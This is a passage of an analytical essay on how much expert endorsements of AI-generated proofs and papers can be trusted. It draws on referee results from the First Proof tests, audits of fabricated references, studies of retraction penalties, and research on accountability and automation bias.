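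The more dangerous errors were in citations. For a problem by Larry Guth, a geometer at MIT, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers that was essentially the statement it had to prove. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem. Another solution relied on an invented definition and credited it to a paper written before anyone had defined the concept in that setting. In a third case, on random processes, the system cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere. The result holds only "almost everywhere", and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in the exceptions this allows. The editors thought a non-expert would have struggled to isolate this error.

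As in these examples, the referees repeatedly reported that the AI systems proved routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, often with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a citation that did not support the claim. A specialist knows which step ought to be hard and can go straight to it, but someone from a neighbouring field may take pages of detail as a sign that the whole proof was done carefully.

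### How far the referees agreed

The referees rarely disagreed about whether a proof worked, and the editors' summaries describe no case in which one referee accepted a proof that another rejected as wrong. They disagreed mostly about how serious a flaw was. On one solution in tropical geometry, the referees debated whether a major gap called for rejection or major revisions. The AI-generated proof relied on a "fact" wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees spent a lot of time trying to prove it and decided that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

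The referees did differ in what they noticed. One referee of a solution in computability theory, the study of what computers can in principle work out, complained only about the wording. The other, who rated the solution essentially flawless, said a passage describing the proof's strategy was "at best misleading" and possibly false, though nothing depended on it. Both referees who gave a verdict on a flawed proof about von Neumann algebras wanted major revisions. One estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair the write-up, and the other named a specific ingredient missing from a definition.

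How often referees agree is evidence of how reliably they catch errors. If two referees work independently and each catches a fraction s of bad proofs, then both catch s/(2 − s) of the bad proofs that at least one of them catches. Not counting the five solutions that the AI systems had labelled incomplete, 17 failed. If s were 80%, both referees would catch two thirds of these, and one referee would miss about six. Even at 95%, one referee would miss one or two. The summaries describe no such misses, so s was probably very high for these errors.

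I would not put much weight on the exact number. The referees sat in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions, though only for clarification. More importantly, errors that every referee missed do not appear in the reports. If all specialists catch the same half of the errors and miss the rest, the referees will always agree, even though s is only 50%. To measure s, the organisers would have to plant errors, as the medical trials did, or compare the referees' verdicts with formal proofs.

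### Conditions that an endorser rarely has

The referees also had advantages that an endorser usually lacks. Their comments show that they knew the problem authors' solutions. They could also compare up to four attempts at the same problem. A mathematician deciding whether to sign a proof of an open problem has nothing to compare it with.

The organisers also gave each referee modest research funding. Thirty people worked for two days, a total of 60 days of expert work, or about a day and a half for each solution of at most 12 pages. Journals typically take half a year or more over a proof, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, which quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, as calling the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task". Moskowitz's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* quotes Mohammed Abouzaid, another organiser,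 who considered "how hard it is to check these solutions" a main finding. Some correct proofs were so strange or clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. In First Proof's informal first round, in February 2026, some solutions had been nearly impossible to vet.

The organisers kept the referees anonymous, so these mathematicians had no public reputation at stake. They found the errors using their expertise, with a quiet room and two free days to work.

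It would be difficult to provide the same conditions for everything that AI systems now produce. At a day and a half each, OpenAI's 722 papers from October 2026 would take about 1,100 days of specialists' time even if none were longer than 12 pages, and many are longer. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 62-page paper that settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. The paper depends on two others in the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote. A referee could check all 62 pages correctly and still miss an error in one of the other two papers. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, which leaves more than half for people to read.

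### Better systems leave fewer errors to study

The systems in the June test are already out of date. First Proof (2026) ran a third batch in October, with ten new problems, five AI systems and thirty reviewers who met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University. ProofCouncil, the harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, solved nine of the ten problems, up from six in June. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, compared with five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Every solution from Humanize, a harness that used the open-weight model Kimi K3, contained major errors.

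This batch also gave negative marks for wrong answers, so a system would do better to submit nothing than a bad proof. According to the scores in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's entry, Siege, withheld five answers and got three of the other five right.

A better system mostly raises a reader's prior that a proof is correct. If nine in ten of a system's proofs are right, and a specialist catches 90% of the bad ones, her approval raises the reader's probability from 90% to 99%. But testing her on such a system gives very little evidence that she catches 90%, because there are few bad proofs to catch. ProofCouncil gave its referees only one. The remaining errors may also be harder to see than the invented theorems of June, since a harness that checks its own work should remove the obvious ones first, but this is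 a guess that the October scores do not settle.

Poor writing still makes checking slow. First Proof found that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, although seven of those from ProofCouncil, which uses the same model, did. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition. Checking is also now far more expensive than writing. GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36 to produce, while specialists would need a day or more to read each one properly.

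### What people find when they use a proof

Refereeing is only one way to look for errors. People who try to use a proof, or to rewrite it, read it differently.

One of the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 concerned quantum parallel repetition, which is the study of how quickly two players' chances of winning many copies of a game at once shrink as the number of copies grows. The players can't communicate but share entangled particles. Later readers found a reversed condition in this chapter, which is the subject of *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*. Such an error is usually easy to fix but very easy to miss, because it looks almost exactly like the correct condition. Someone who has to satisfy the condition in their own argument is more likely to notice the error than someone reading for plausibility. Other researchers already cite the chapter, for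 instance in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (2026).

Two computer scientists went much further with a proof they received from Anthropic. An employee there had asked an internal Claude model to verify and improve some constructions in cryptography. Claude instead found an algorithm that broke two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and researchers had assumed that no method could take as few as, say, n^1.99. The other was a similar assumption about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, where the standard method takes about n³ steps for n points.

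Anthropic shared Claude's algorithm with Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams in September 2026. Their paper the next month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), presents algorithms that solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and the shortest-paths problem in about n^2.9995. They kept the core of Claude's algorithm but presented it differently, replaced one part of the argument with published results, and added their own version that answers queries one at a time. They were unusually well placed to judge the algorithm because they had already tried the same kind of approach with other algebraic identities and failed. They used Claude to help check details, and they take full responsibility for the paper. Anthropic had a model verify the main results in Lean only after they had finished writing.

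The Lean proof confirmed that the experts had been right to trust the argument. But because the algorithm was correct, the case can't show how often such experts would catch a mistake. It does show that a convincing check can take several weeks of work by two leading specialists on the exact problem.

Their work made the next check cheaper. On October 14, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, rebuilt the central step around a short identity, with some help from AI systems and at the price of a smaller improvement in speed. Take any numbers x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂, y₃, p₁, p₂, q₁ and q₂, and set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. Then, adding up over j = 1, 2, 3,

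Σ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂.

School algebra is enough to multiply out the brackets and see that everything cancels except the right-hand side. The left-hand side uses six products to compute two, which is wasteful on its own. But the x's and y's can be anything, so the algorithm can choose them so that each of the six products also helps to compute many other answers. It saves time by computing each product once and reusing it.

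An error in Claude's central idea would have had to go unnoticed in both reconstructions. The check isn't fully independent, because Karingula and Lovett take one step of the shortest-paths argument from Alman and Vassilevska Williams. Still, an endorser who has rebuilt an argument in her own way gives much better evidence than one who has read it and found nothing wrong.

### Papers that rest on data or code

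In mathematics, everything an expert needs to find an error is in the proof or in the works it cites. A paper about a survey or a clinical trial can be consistent and still be wrong, because the error may be in data or code that the reviewer never sees. Suppose an AI system analysing a survey drops everyone who skipped one question and doesn't mention it. A reviewer who has only the manuscript has almost no chance of noticing. If she has the raw data and reruns the analysis, she may notice within minutes that the number of respondents has changed.

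Reviewers also miss errors that are easy to find. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports that GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, found more than 50 hallucinated claims that several human reviewers had missed in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The count includes only errors that GPTZero found and reviewers missed, so it doesn't show how often reviewers catch such errors. Like the Hong Kong fertility paper, which was published with invented references that its authors hadn't noticed, it suggests that many reviewers never check. Reviewers who miss an invented reference usually lack effort rather than ability, since a search takes a minute.

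More effort from experts may not be the best way to catch more errors. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had judged the human reviews unusually good. They also cite two other recent comparisons with conflicting results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles at BMJ Open, while editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria. A better review doesn't necessarily catch more errors, so a trial with planted errors would be a more direct test.

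An endorser can at least run and test AI-written code, which reveals errors that make the program crash or give an absurd answer. Testing is much less useful for finding code that runs smoothly but computes the wrong quantity, which is the kind of mistake that matters most in a data analysis. Song's test with planted errors used AI reviewers, so it doesn't measure how many errors human experts would find.

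How much an endorsement should raise a reader's confidence therefore depends on the kind of work. For a proof of a dozen pages, a specialist with a free day and a good idea of how the argument should go probably catches more than 90% of serious errors, so their endorsement would raise a reader's probability that the proof is correct from 70% to about 96%. For a proof of several hundred pages on an open problem, nobody has measured the rate, and the little evidence available comes from experts who spent weeks on much shorter arguments. For an empirical paper, the medical trials suggest that an endorser has a 25–30% chance of catching a given serious error visible in the text, if AI systems' errors are as easy to see as the planted ones. If the error is in the data or the code, an endorsement from someone who has read only the paper adds almost nothing.

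## Are errors exposed, and do endorsers pay for them?

A specialist who could find the error in a proof may have no professional reason to look for it. In the endorsement model, checking a claim is worthwhile only if the expected penalty for signing a false one (qL) is larger than the benefit of signing (B), even when checking takes no effort. Most of the evidence on the exposure probability q and the loss L comes from retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a published paper.

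### How often journals retract papers

Retractions are rare. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reports about 31,000 among 107 million papers published between 1992 and 2021. The rate has doubled about every five and a half years but was still only 0.12% for papers published in 2021. In the last decade of the data, the typical retraction came about two years after publication.

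These figures don't give q directly, because most unretracted papers are presumably sound. Suppose 5% of papers contain an error serious enough to justify retraction. Journals would then be retracting at most 2.4% of those papers. If errors came to light in no other way, L would have to be more than 40 times B to deter someone from signing a paper they knew to be wrong. For the expected penalty to be five times the benefit, as in the earlier examples, L would have to be about 200 times B. If only 1% of papers contained such an error, the two multiples would be about 8 and 40.

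For honest mistakes, q is probably lower still. Misconduct and other ethical violations accounted for 60% of retractions as of April 2026, according to Bradford's *Rising Retraction Rates*. Some of the growth in retractions also comes from publishers retracting fraudulent papers in bulk. Retraction Watch, which keeps the main database of retractions, attributes the peak around 2023 to 11,000 papers that Wiley retracted after buying the publisher Hindawi. Thousands of them came from paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fabricated papers, so these figures are weak evidence about the risk to a mathematician who missed a gap in a proof.

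But retractions undercount the errors that people find. Somebody has to report the error and get an editor to act, and publishers don't always respond, as two researchers who study the problem told Bradford. STAT's *Mistakes Happen in Research But Corrections Often Don't* (2023) blames overwhelmed editors and a culture of fear around corrections. Journals may also issue a correction rather than a retraction if only a small part of a paper is wrong.

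Mark Hanson, an immunologist at the University of Exeter who also studies scientific publishing, thinks that scientists simply move on from bad studies. If he is right, specialists often know that a result is wrong while readers in the next field have no way to tell. The endorser could still lose the respect of those specialists, whose opinion matters most to her. Her q may therefore be much higher than an estimate based on retractions, especially for an important theorem that others try to use. Nobody has good numbers for such informal exposure.

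### What a retraction costs

Researchers usually measure the loss by checking whether other scientists cite the author's earlier papers less after the retraction. Those papers haven't changed, so a drop in citations suggests that scientists now trust the author less.

*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined how retractions across the sciences affect citations to an author's earlier papers, starting from 1,423 retractions. Those citations fell by an average of 6.9% a year compared with closely matched papers by other people. The loss disappeared if the authors had reported the error themselves, which they had in about 22% of retractions. The retracted papers lost more than 80% of their citations either way. So other scientists dropped the claim but still trusted authors who had reported their own error.

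Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, compared 376 faculty members at US medical schools who had a paper retracted with 759 who had published in the same issues of the same journals. They left out earlier papers on the same subject as the retracted one, to avoid confusing distrust of the author with a loss of interest in the topic. Citations to the remaining papers fell by 10.7% relative to the comparison group. The drop was 17.6% after misconduct and 8.2% after an honest mistake, such as a contaminated sample or a statistical error.

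They also looked at whether eminent scientists suffer more:

| Author's standing before the retraction | Drop after an honest mistake | Drop after misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Most-cited quarter | 7.6% | 17.4% |
| Other three quarters | 9.2% | 9.5% |

Eminent authors paid a much larger penalty for misconduct than for a mistake. The evidence that they also paid more for misconduct than less eminent authors did is weaker. For honest mistakes, eminence made little difference, which is a problem for readers who assume that a famous endorser has more to lose from a missed error. (A famous author has more citations to lose, of course, but the percentage is about the same.)

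Within a team, the penalty seems to fall mainly on junior people. Jin, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, compared coauthors on the same retracted paper and found that eminent ones lost few citations because of misconduct. Azoulay and colleagues summarize the results as showing that senior authors mostly escaped, while their junior collaborators often suffered severely and some saw their careers end. The two studies are compatible, because Azoulay and colleagues mostly compared one laboratory head with another. They suggest that colleagues already have a firm opinion of an established scientist, so one bad paper changes it less than it changes their opinion of a student. When a professor and a student sign the same AI-written paper, readers may therefore be relying mostly on the professor's name, even though the professor has less at stake.

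Some of the penalty falls on people who never endorsed the false claim. In *Guilt by association* (2019), Hussinger and Pellens studied 36 cases of misconduct confirmed by the US Office of Research Integrity. They identified 856 scientists who had published with the culprits in the previous five years but had no part in the affected papers. Other researchers then cited these scientists 8–9% less than a comparison group of 1,149 scientists who had worked with holders of similar grants. Azoulay and colleagues found a penalty of about the same size for scientists who had made an honest mistake themselves, although the two studies measured citations differently.

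The effect may be limited to prominent cases of fraud. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016), based on 1,666 retracted articles, found no sign that the penalty spread to innocent colleagues. If the penalty does spread, it gives scientists a reason to choose collaborators carefully, but also to keep quiet about a collaborator's misconduct. Hussinger and Pellens worry about this silence, which would lower q.

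An endorser can lose more than citations. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, studied 14,579 researchers whose papers were retracted between 1990 and 2015. Of those who stopped publishing, 45.9% did so in the year of the retraction or the year before. Many young researchers leave after a paper or two anyway, so the better evidence is a comparison of 2,743 of these researchers with similar people who had no retraction. Those with a retraction left earlier, and the gap was wider when the retraction attracted more attention online.

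Researchers found no online attention to about 64% of the retracted papers they studied. Authors who kept publishing after a retraction kept more of their old collaborators and gained more new ones than similar authors without a retraction. The collaborators they kept were less senior and less productive on average, but there was no clear difference when the retraction was for an honest mistake.

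### Whether colleagues forgive an honest mistake

These studies suggest that scientists care a good deal about why a paper was wrong, and surveys suggest the same. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 US adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers to judge scientists whose results did or did not hold up. Respondents based their judgments more on how the scientists worked and responded to the new evidence than on whether the original result was true. They also thought better of a scientist with boring but certain results than of one with exciting but uncertain results, although the researchers among them expected the second to get more rewards.

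This is probably healthy, because if colleagues punished every error equally, scientists would avoid difficult problems and hide their mistakes. But it means L depends on what colleagues think the endorser should have done, and may be small when she did nothing obviously wrong.

The retracted authors in Azoulay and colleagues' study had an average of about 63 earlier papers, so losing 8.2% of the citations to them is like losing the citations to about five papers. If signing one more paper is worth one paper's citations, the loss L is about five times the benefit B, and the risk of an honest mistake deters the author only if q is above 20%. For misconduct, where the drop is 17.6%, q would have to be above 9%. This rough estimate leaves out jobs, grants and embarrassment, any of which could matter more than citations. It also leaves out the extra benefit of a false paper before it is retracted.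 Azoulay and colleagues cite evidence that retracted papers receive unusually many citations until then.

Scientists may fear exposure more than these numbers justify. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* surveyed 281 published scientists about what happens when other people can't reproduce a result. The scientists expected more damage to their own careers than to a colleague's in the same situation, according to McKelvey, in *Scientist's reputation may not crumble when research is scrutinized, study says*. A defender of reputational stakes could cite this finding, because an endorser who wrongly believes that one error would ruin her will check as carefully as if it were true. I doubt that belief would last if people signed many AI-written papers and saw their colleagues' careers survive the errors.

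If an AI-generated proof contains an error that no expert could have found, endorsing the proof looks like an honest mistake. Azoulay and colleagues' model predicts almost no penalty for the endorser, because reliable and unreliable scientists would be equally likely to miss the error.

But colleagues may not see it that way. The mistakes in these studies happened in work the authors or their teams had done themselves. Signing several hundred pages of AI-generated argument without being able to follow it is arguably careless, even if no amount of care would have revealed the error. Ebersole and colleagues' results suggest that people judge carelessness harshly. Nobody seems to have compared the penalty for an undetectable AI error with the penalty for an ordinary mistake. A survey could do this fairly cheaply by describing the same false theorem to different groups of mathematicians and varying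 only who wrote the proof and whether an expert could have found the gap.

### arXiv's penalty for unchecked AI text

In May 2026 arXiv announced a penalty for signing a paper without checking it, whether or not its main claim is false. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, said that under its code of conduct every author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents, however they were produced. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model wrote, they face a one-year ban. After that, they can post a paper on arXiv only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted it.

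Dietterich's examples of such evidence, as listed in Research Information, include a reference to a work that doesn't exist and a leftover comment from the chatbot, such as an offer to make changes to a summary or an instruction to replace the numbers in a table with real ones. According to The Next Web, a moderator has to find the evidence, a section chair has to confirm it, and authors can appeal.

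The reasoning behind the rule is sound but limited. A leftover chatbot comment is itself harmless, but it shows that nobody read that page carefully, and Dietterich concludes that readers "can't trust anything in the paper". The penalty is also large compared with the effort of avoiding it, since an author can look up every reference in an afternoon.

The main doubt is whether arXiv can enforce its ban. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that thousands of manuscripts with invented references probably reach arXiv every year (*Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, 2026). Staff would have to judge each case and handle appeals. If arXiv punishes only a few cases, he argued, authors have little reason to stop. In the model's terms, the expected penalty for an error can be low even when the error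 is easy to see, because nobody has time to act on it. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity expert at the Free University of Berlin, was more positive. She said that science had many rules but few ways of enforcing them, and saw the ban as aimed mainly at paper mills.

Vitomir Kovanovic, a professor at Adelaide University, objected in ScienceAlert that the ban applies to every author on the paper. One person's invented reference could shut out dozens or hundreds of colleagues who had trusted each other to handle separate parts. He also noted that arXiv has no equivalent ban for illogical arguments or poor evidence. A collective penalty gives coauthors a reason to check each other's work, but in a group of several hundred, most probably wouldn't.

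As The Next Web points out, the rule won't catch claims that are plausible but wrong. Those are the errors that matter most here, and even perfect enforcement would do little about them. A mathematician could have software check the references, delete the chatbot's comments and post a false proof that she had never read. The ban could even make careless papers harder to recognise, because readers would lose the warning that invented references give them if authors learned to clean up the references without reading the rest.

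### What could expose more errors

Automated checking could raise q much more than a new rule could. The audit behind infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (2026) covered nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, far more than people could have read. It could establish whether the cited works existed, but not whether they supported the claims. Kovanovic suggests that AI systems could also run quick checks on a paper's statistics.

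Audits that look for mistakes in the argument itself, such as those by Castillo-Ramirez and Gehrunger described earlier, have been much smaller. But if only a small fraction of the errors they found would have led to a retraction, a cheap audit of this kind could increase q many times over.

Formal verification can also expose errors in proofs too long for anyone to reread. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that it had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, completed the formalization in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

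Mathematicians had relied on the theorem for decades, and the formal version confirmed that they were right to. But the errors show how long a mistake can stay in print even when many specialists care about the result. Some authors' mistakes were exposed too late to harm them. Daniel Gorenstein, who led the effort to prove the classification, died in 1992.

Future audits could still influence people who sign papers now. If the mathematician expects AI systems to go through the whole literature within a few years, q rises for her just as it did when she released her records, and signing without checking may no longer be worthwhile. She then has a reason to check first, provided she can find errors with reasonable effort.

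L also depends on when the audit becomes available. If a tool that can find the error appears five years after she signs, colleagues may accept that nobody could have known. They will be less forgiving if she could have run the tool in an hour on the day she signed. Easy audits therefore add most to the value of a signature when endorsers can use them before they sign.

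## Does having a reputation at risk make people check?

Colleagues can't punish an endorser until somebody has found the error, so the prospect of punishment makes signatures more informative only if scientists think of it before signing and check the claim. The mathematician in the endorsement model checks whenever the benefit to her outweighs the effort, but real people may be too busy or too trusting. Psychologists have tested this mostly by telling some participants that they will have to justify their answers, then comparing them with participants who don't expect to.

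### When accountability improves judgement

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed these experiments and found that accountability reliably improves thinking only under special conditions. People must know they are accountable before they form an opinion. They must not know what their audience thinks, and they must believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock later told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

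Accountability does not always make people check, as an experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) shows in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. Participants who knew their audience's views shifted their own towards them. Those who didn't know tried to anticipate objections, which is what a reader would want from an endorser. But participants who had already committed themselves to a position put most of their effort into defending it.

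A mathematician who reads a proof before anyone has announced it is fairly close to the good conditions. She is in a worse position if an AI company has already announced the theorem to general admiration, because she knows what people hope to hear. After she signs, her stake gives her a reason to defend the proof. This could lower the exposure probability q, since one of the people best placed to notice an error would now prefer not to find one.

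Accountability can also make people easier to mislead. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which it improved people's probability estimates and others in which it made them more susceptible to irrelevant details and to plausible but faulty reasoning. This susceptibility is worrying for AI-written proofs, which often cover the routine steps in detail and the hard one too briefly. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising professionals took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize information that the people they answered to would accept, rather than more accurate information.

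Tetlock and Mellers distinguish accountability for outcomes from accountability for the process of reaching a judgement. A reputational stake mostly makes people accountable for outcomes, because colleagues react when a claim turns out to be false. arXiv's ban for unchecked AI text makes them accountable for process. People may respond to outcome accountability by herding or manipulating the score, and to process accountability by following the required steps without real care.

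Holding people accountable for both their process and their results seems to help. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports that forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for their process. However, forecasters soon find out whether they were right and can change their habits, while someone who puts their name to a false theorem may not learn of the error for ten years.

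### Catching an automated aid's mistakes

The experiments closest to the case of an endorser with an AI system come from aviation. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a flight simulation with 80 students. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch gauges and a map, and press the right button at each of 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid that told them when and how to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

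At six events the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. At six other events the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Only one student never did. (Students with the aid still did better over all 100 events, because it was usually right.)

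The students in the simulator could have caught every one of these mistakes by looking at another part of the screen. In later studies, Skitka put the aid's advice and the gauge readings side by side, and people showed no general preference for the aid. The students had mostly failed to look. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls this weak automation bias and distinguishes it from the strong kind, in which people know about the contrary evidence but follow the system anyway.

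A reputational stake should work best against the weak kind, because people need only a reason to look. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a similar simulated flight. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than those who did not expect to justify anything. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students identifying targets in a simulated battle. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

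Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more. But the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

One explanation is that pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's questions add little. Scientists may be more like the pilots than the students, since their names are on everything they publish. If so, journals would probably gain little by reminding them of their responsibility.

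These aids gave short instructions that people could check against a gauge in a second. Checking an AI-written argument takes far longer, and there is usually no gauge to compare it with. The experiments support the idea that accountability makes people check when checking is easy, but they give little evidence about whether it would make someone work through 300 pages.

### Referees who signed their names

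Journals have tested something closer to scientific endorsement by randomly choosing which referees to name. In a BMJ trial that van Rooyen and colleagues published in 1999, each of 125 papers went to two reviewers. One reviewer, chosen at random, was told that their name would be shown to the authors.

The editors rated the named reviewers' work no better than the anonymous reviewers'. The two groups took about the same time and made similar recommendations. But 35% of those asked to sign their reviews declined to review, compared with 23% of those asked to review anonymously.

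Walsh and colleagues got a more favourable result at the British Journal of Psychiatry in 2000. They first asked reviewers whether they would sign their reviews, and 245 (76%) agreed. They then randomly assigned 408 manuscripts to signed or unsigned review by these volunteers. The signed reviews were somewhat better and more polite, and took longer to write. Reviewers who signed were also more likely to recommend publication.

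That last effect could cancel the benefit for a reader who sees only that a paper was accepted. Suppose an anonymous reviewer approves 90% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If signing her reviews raised those rates to 95% and 40%, the ratio would fall to about 2.4, even though her comments had improved.

In a 2010 BMJ trial, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans told some reviewers that the journal might post their signed reports online. These reviewers spent about 25 minutes longer on their reviews than the others, but the reviews were not noticeably better.

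A defender of reputational stakes can object that these referees risked very little. Hardly anyone remembers who reviewed a paper that later proves wrong, but an author who has just received a harsh review knows who wrote it and may resent them. The trials therefore tested the effect of answering to an interested party more than the effect of qL. They also did not measure how many errors the reviewers caught. They are better evidence about refusals to review. People who get little from a task will avoid it if it also exposes them to trouble, as the model predicts when B is small.

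### References that anyone can look up

Authors have much more at stake than referees, and they are responsible for their references. Invented references show whether authors make one of the easiest checks in science, confirming that a cited work exists.

The best-known figure for how often papers cite nonexistent work comes from a research letter that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published in The Lancet in May 2026. Retraction Watch reports that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. The audit covered only biomedical papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, so the rate doesn't apply to science in general. According to Practical Neurology, the audit also left out references without a PubMed identifier, and the team tested how often flagged references were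 really fabricated but not how many fabrications they had missed.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined papers from three leading conferences on computational linguistics, the field that studies language models. The share with an invented reference rose from about 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. Researchers in this field probably knew better than anyone that language models make up references, yet some still published papers containing them.

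A poor audit can count real citations as fabricated. An early version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) classified 939 citations in 50 survey papers as nonexistent, mainly because its software had misread the PDFs. A second audit worked from the authors' source files and found 13 fabricated references out of 9,012 (0.14%), 11 of them in two papers.

Nobody knows how many drafts contained an invented reference to begin with, so the figure of one in 277 doesn't show that nearly all authors check. If 5% of drafts did, authors and editors removed the problem from about 93% of them; if only 0.5% did, from about 28%.

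In one paper from the Lancet audit, 18 of the 30 references were fake, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. An author who looked up three references at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. So probably either no author checked even three, or one found a fake and submitted the paper anyway.

The incentive to check was weak in practice, regardless of the rules. At the time of the audit by Topaz and colleagues, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references. If the remaining 1.6% is the probability of exposure, the loss from exposure would have to be more than 60 times the benefit of publishing to deter anyone. The true probability is probably higher, because many of the papers were recent and retractions often take two years. Topaz told ThePrint that "most people assume someone is checking".

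Journals with more prestige to lose were not clearly better at keeping out invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of 111 million references, found them in journals at every level of scientific impact, with no steady decline towards the top. Peer review doesn't seem to remove many either. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives that audit's estimated rates for 2025 as 0.27% in PubMed Central, which consists mainly of journal articles, and 0.21% on bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before review. The two collections cover different fields, so the comparison is rough.

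Some authors never had the habit of checking, with or without AI. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, cites a 2026 study, GhostCite, that surveyed 97 researchers and found that 41.5% copied ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them.

### Researchers who knew someone was watching

Researchers behave more carefully when they are observed. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, to think aloud while exploring a body of literature with AI tools, in recorded video calls that lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

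Eight of the 15 participants repeatedly checked names, dates and citations by hand. One read the abstracts first to make sure the tool wasn't "hallucinating or just completely bringing things out of context". Ten used AI only for minor tasks, such as organizing papers, so that less of their work depended on it. All 15 also used shortcuts, such as trusting a paper because they knew its author's earlier work.

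With a stranger listening and no deadline, about half the participants checked by hand. The sample was too small to give a precise rate, and there was no unobserved comparison group. But the participants had nothing to publish from the session, so fear of a retraction can't explain why they checked. They may have checked because someone could see whether they did, and a person signing a manuscript alone has no such observer, even though their reputation is at stake.

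### Eminent people and data they had not seen

In two recent scandals, eminent researchers backed papers without seeing the underlying data. Both cases show that people with a great deal to lose can still skip the decisive check, although neither paper was AI-generated.

In May 2020 The Lancet published a study of about 96,000 hospital patients with COVID-19. It linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to a higher death rate, and within days the World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug. The lead author was Mandeep Mehra, a prominent heart specialist at Harvard. The data came from Surgisphere, a small company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was a coauthor.

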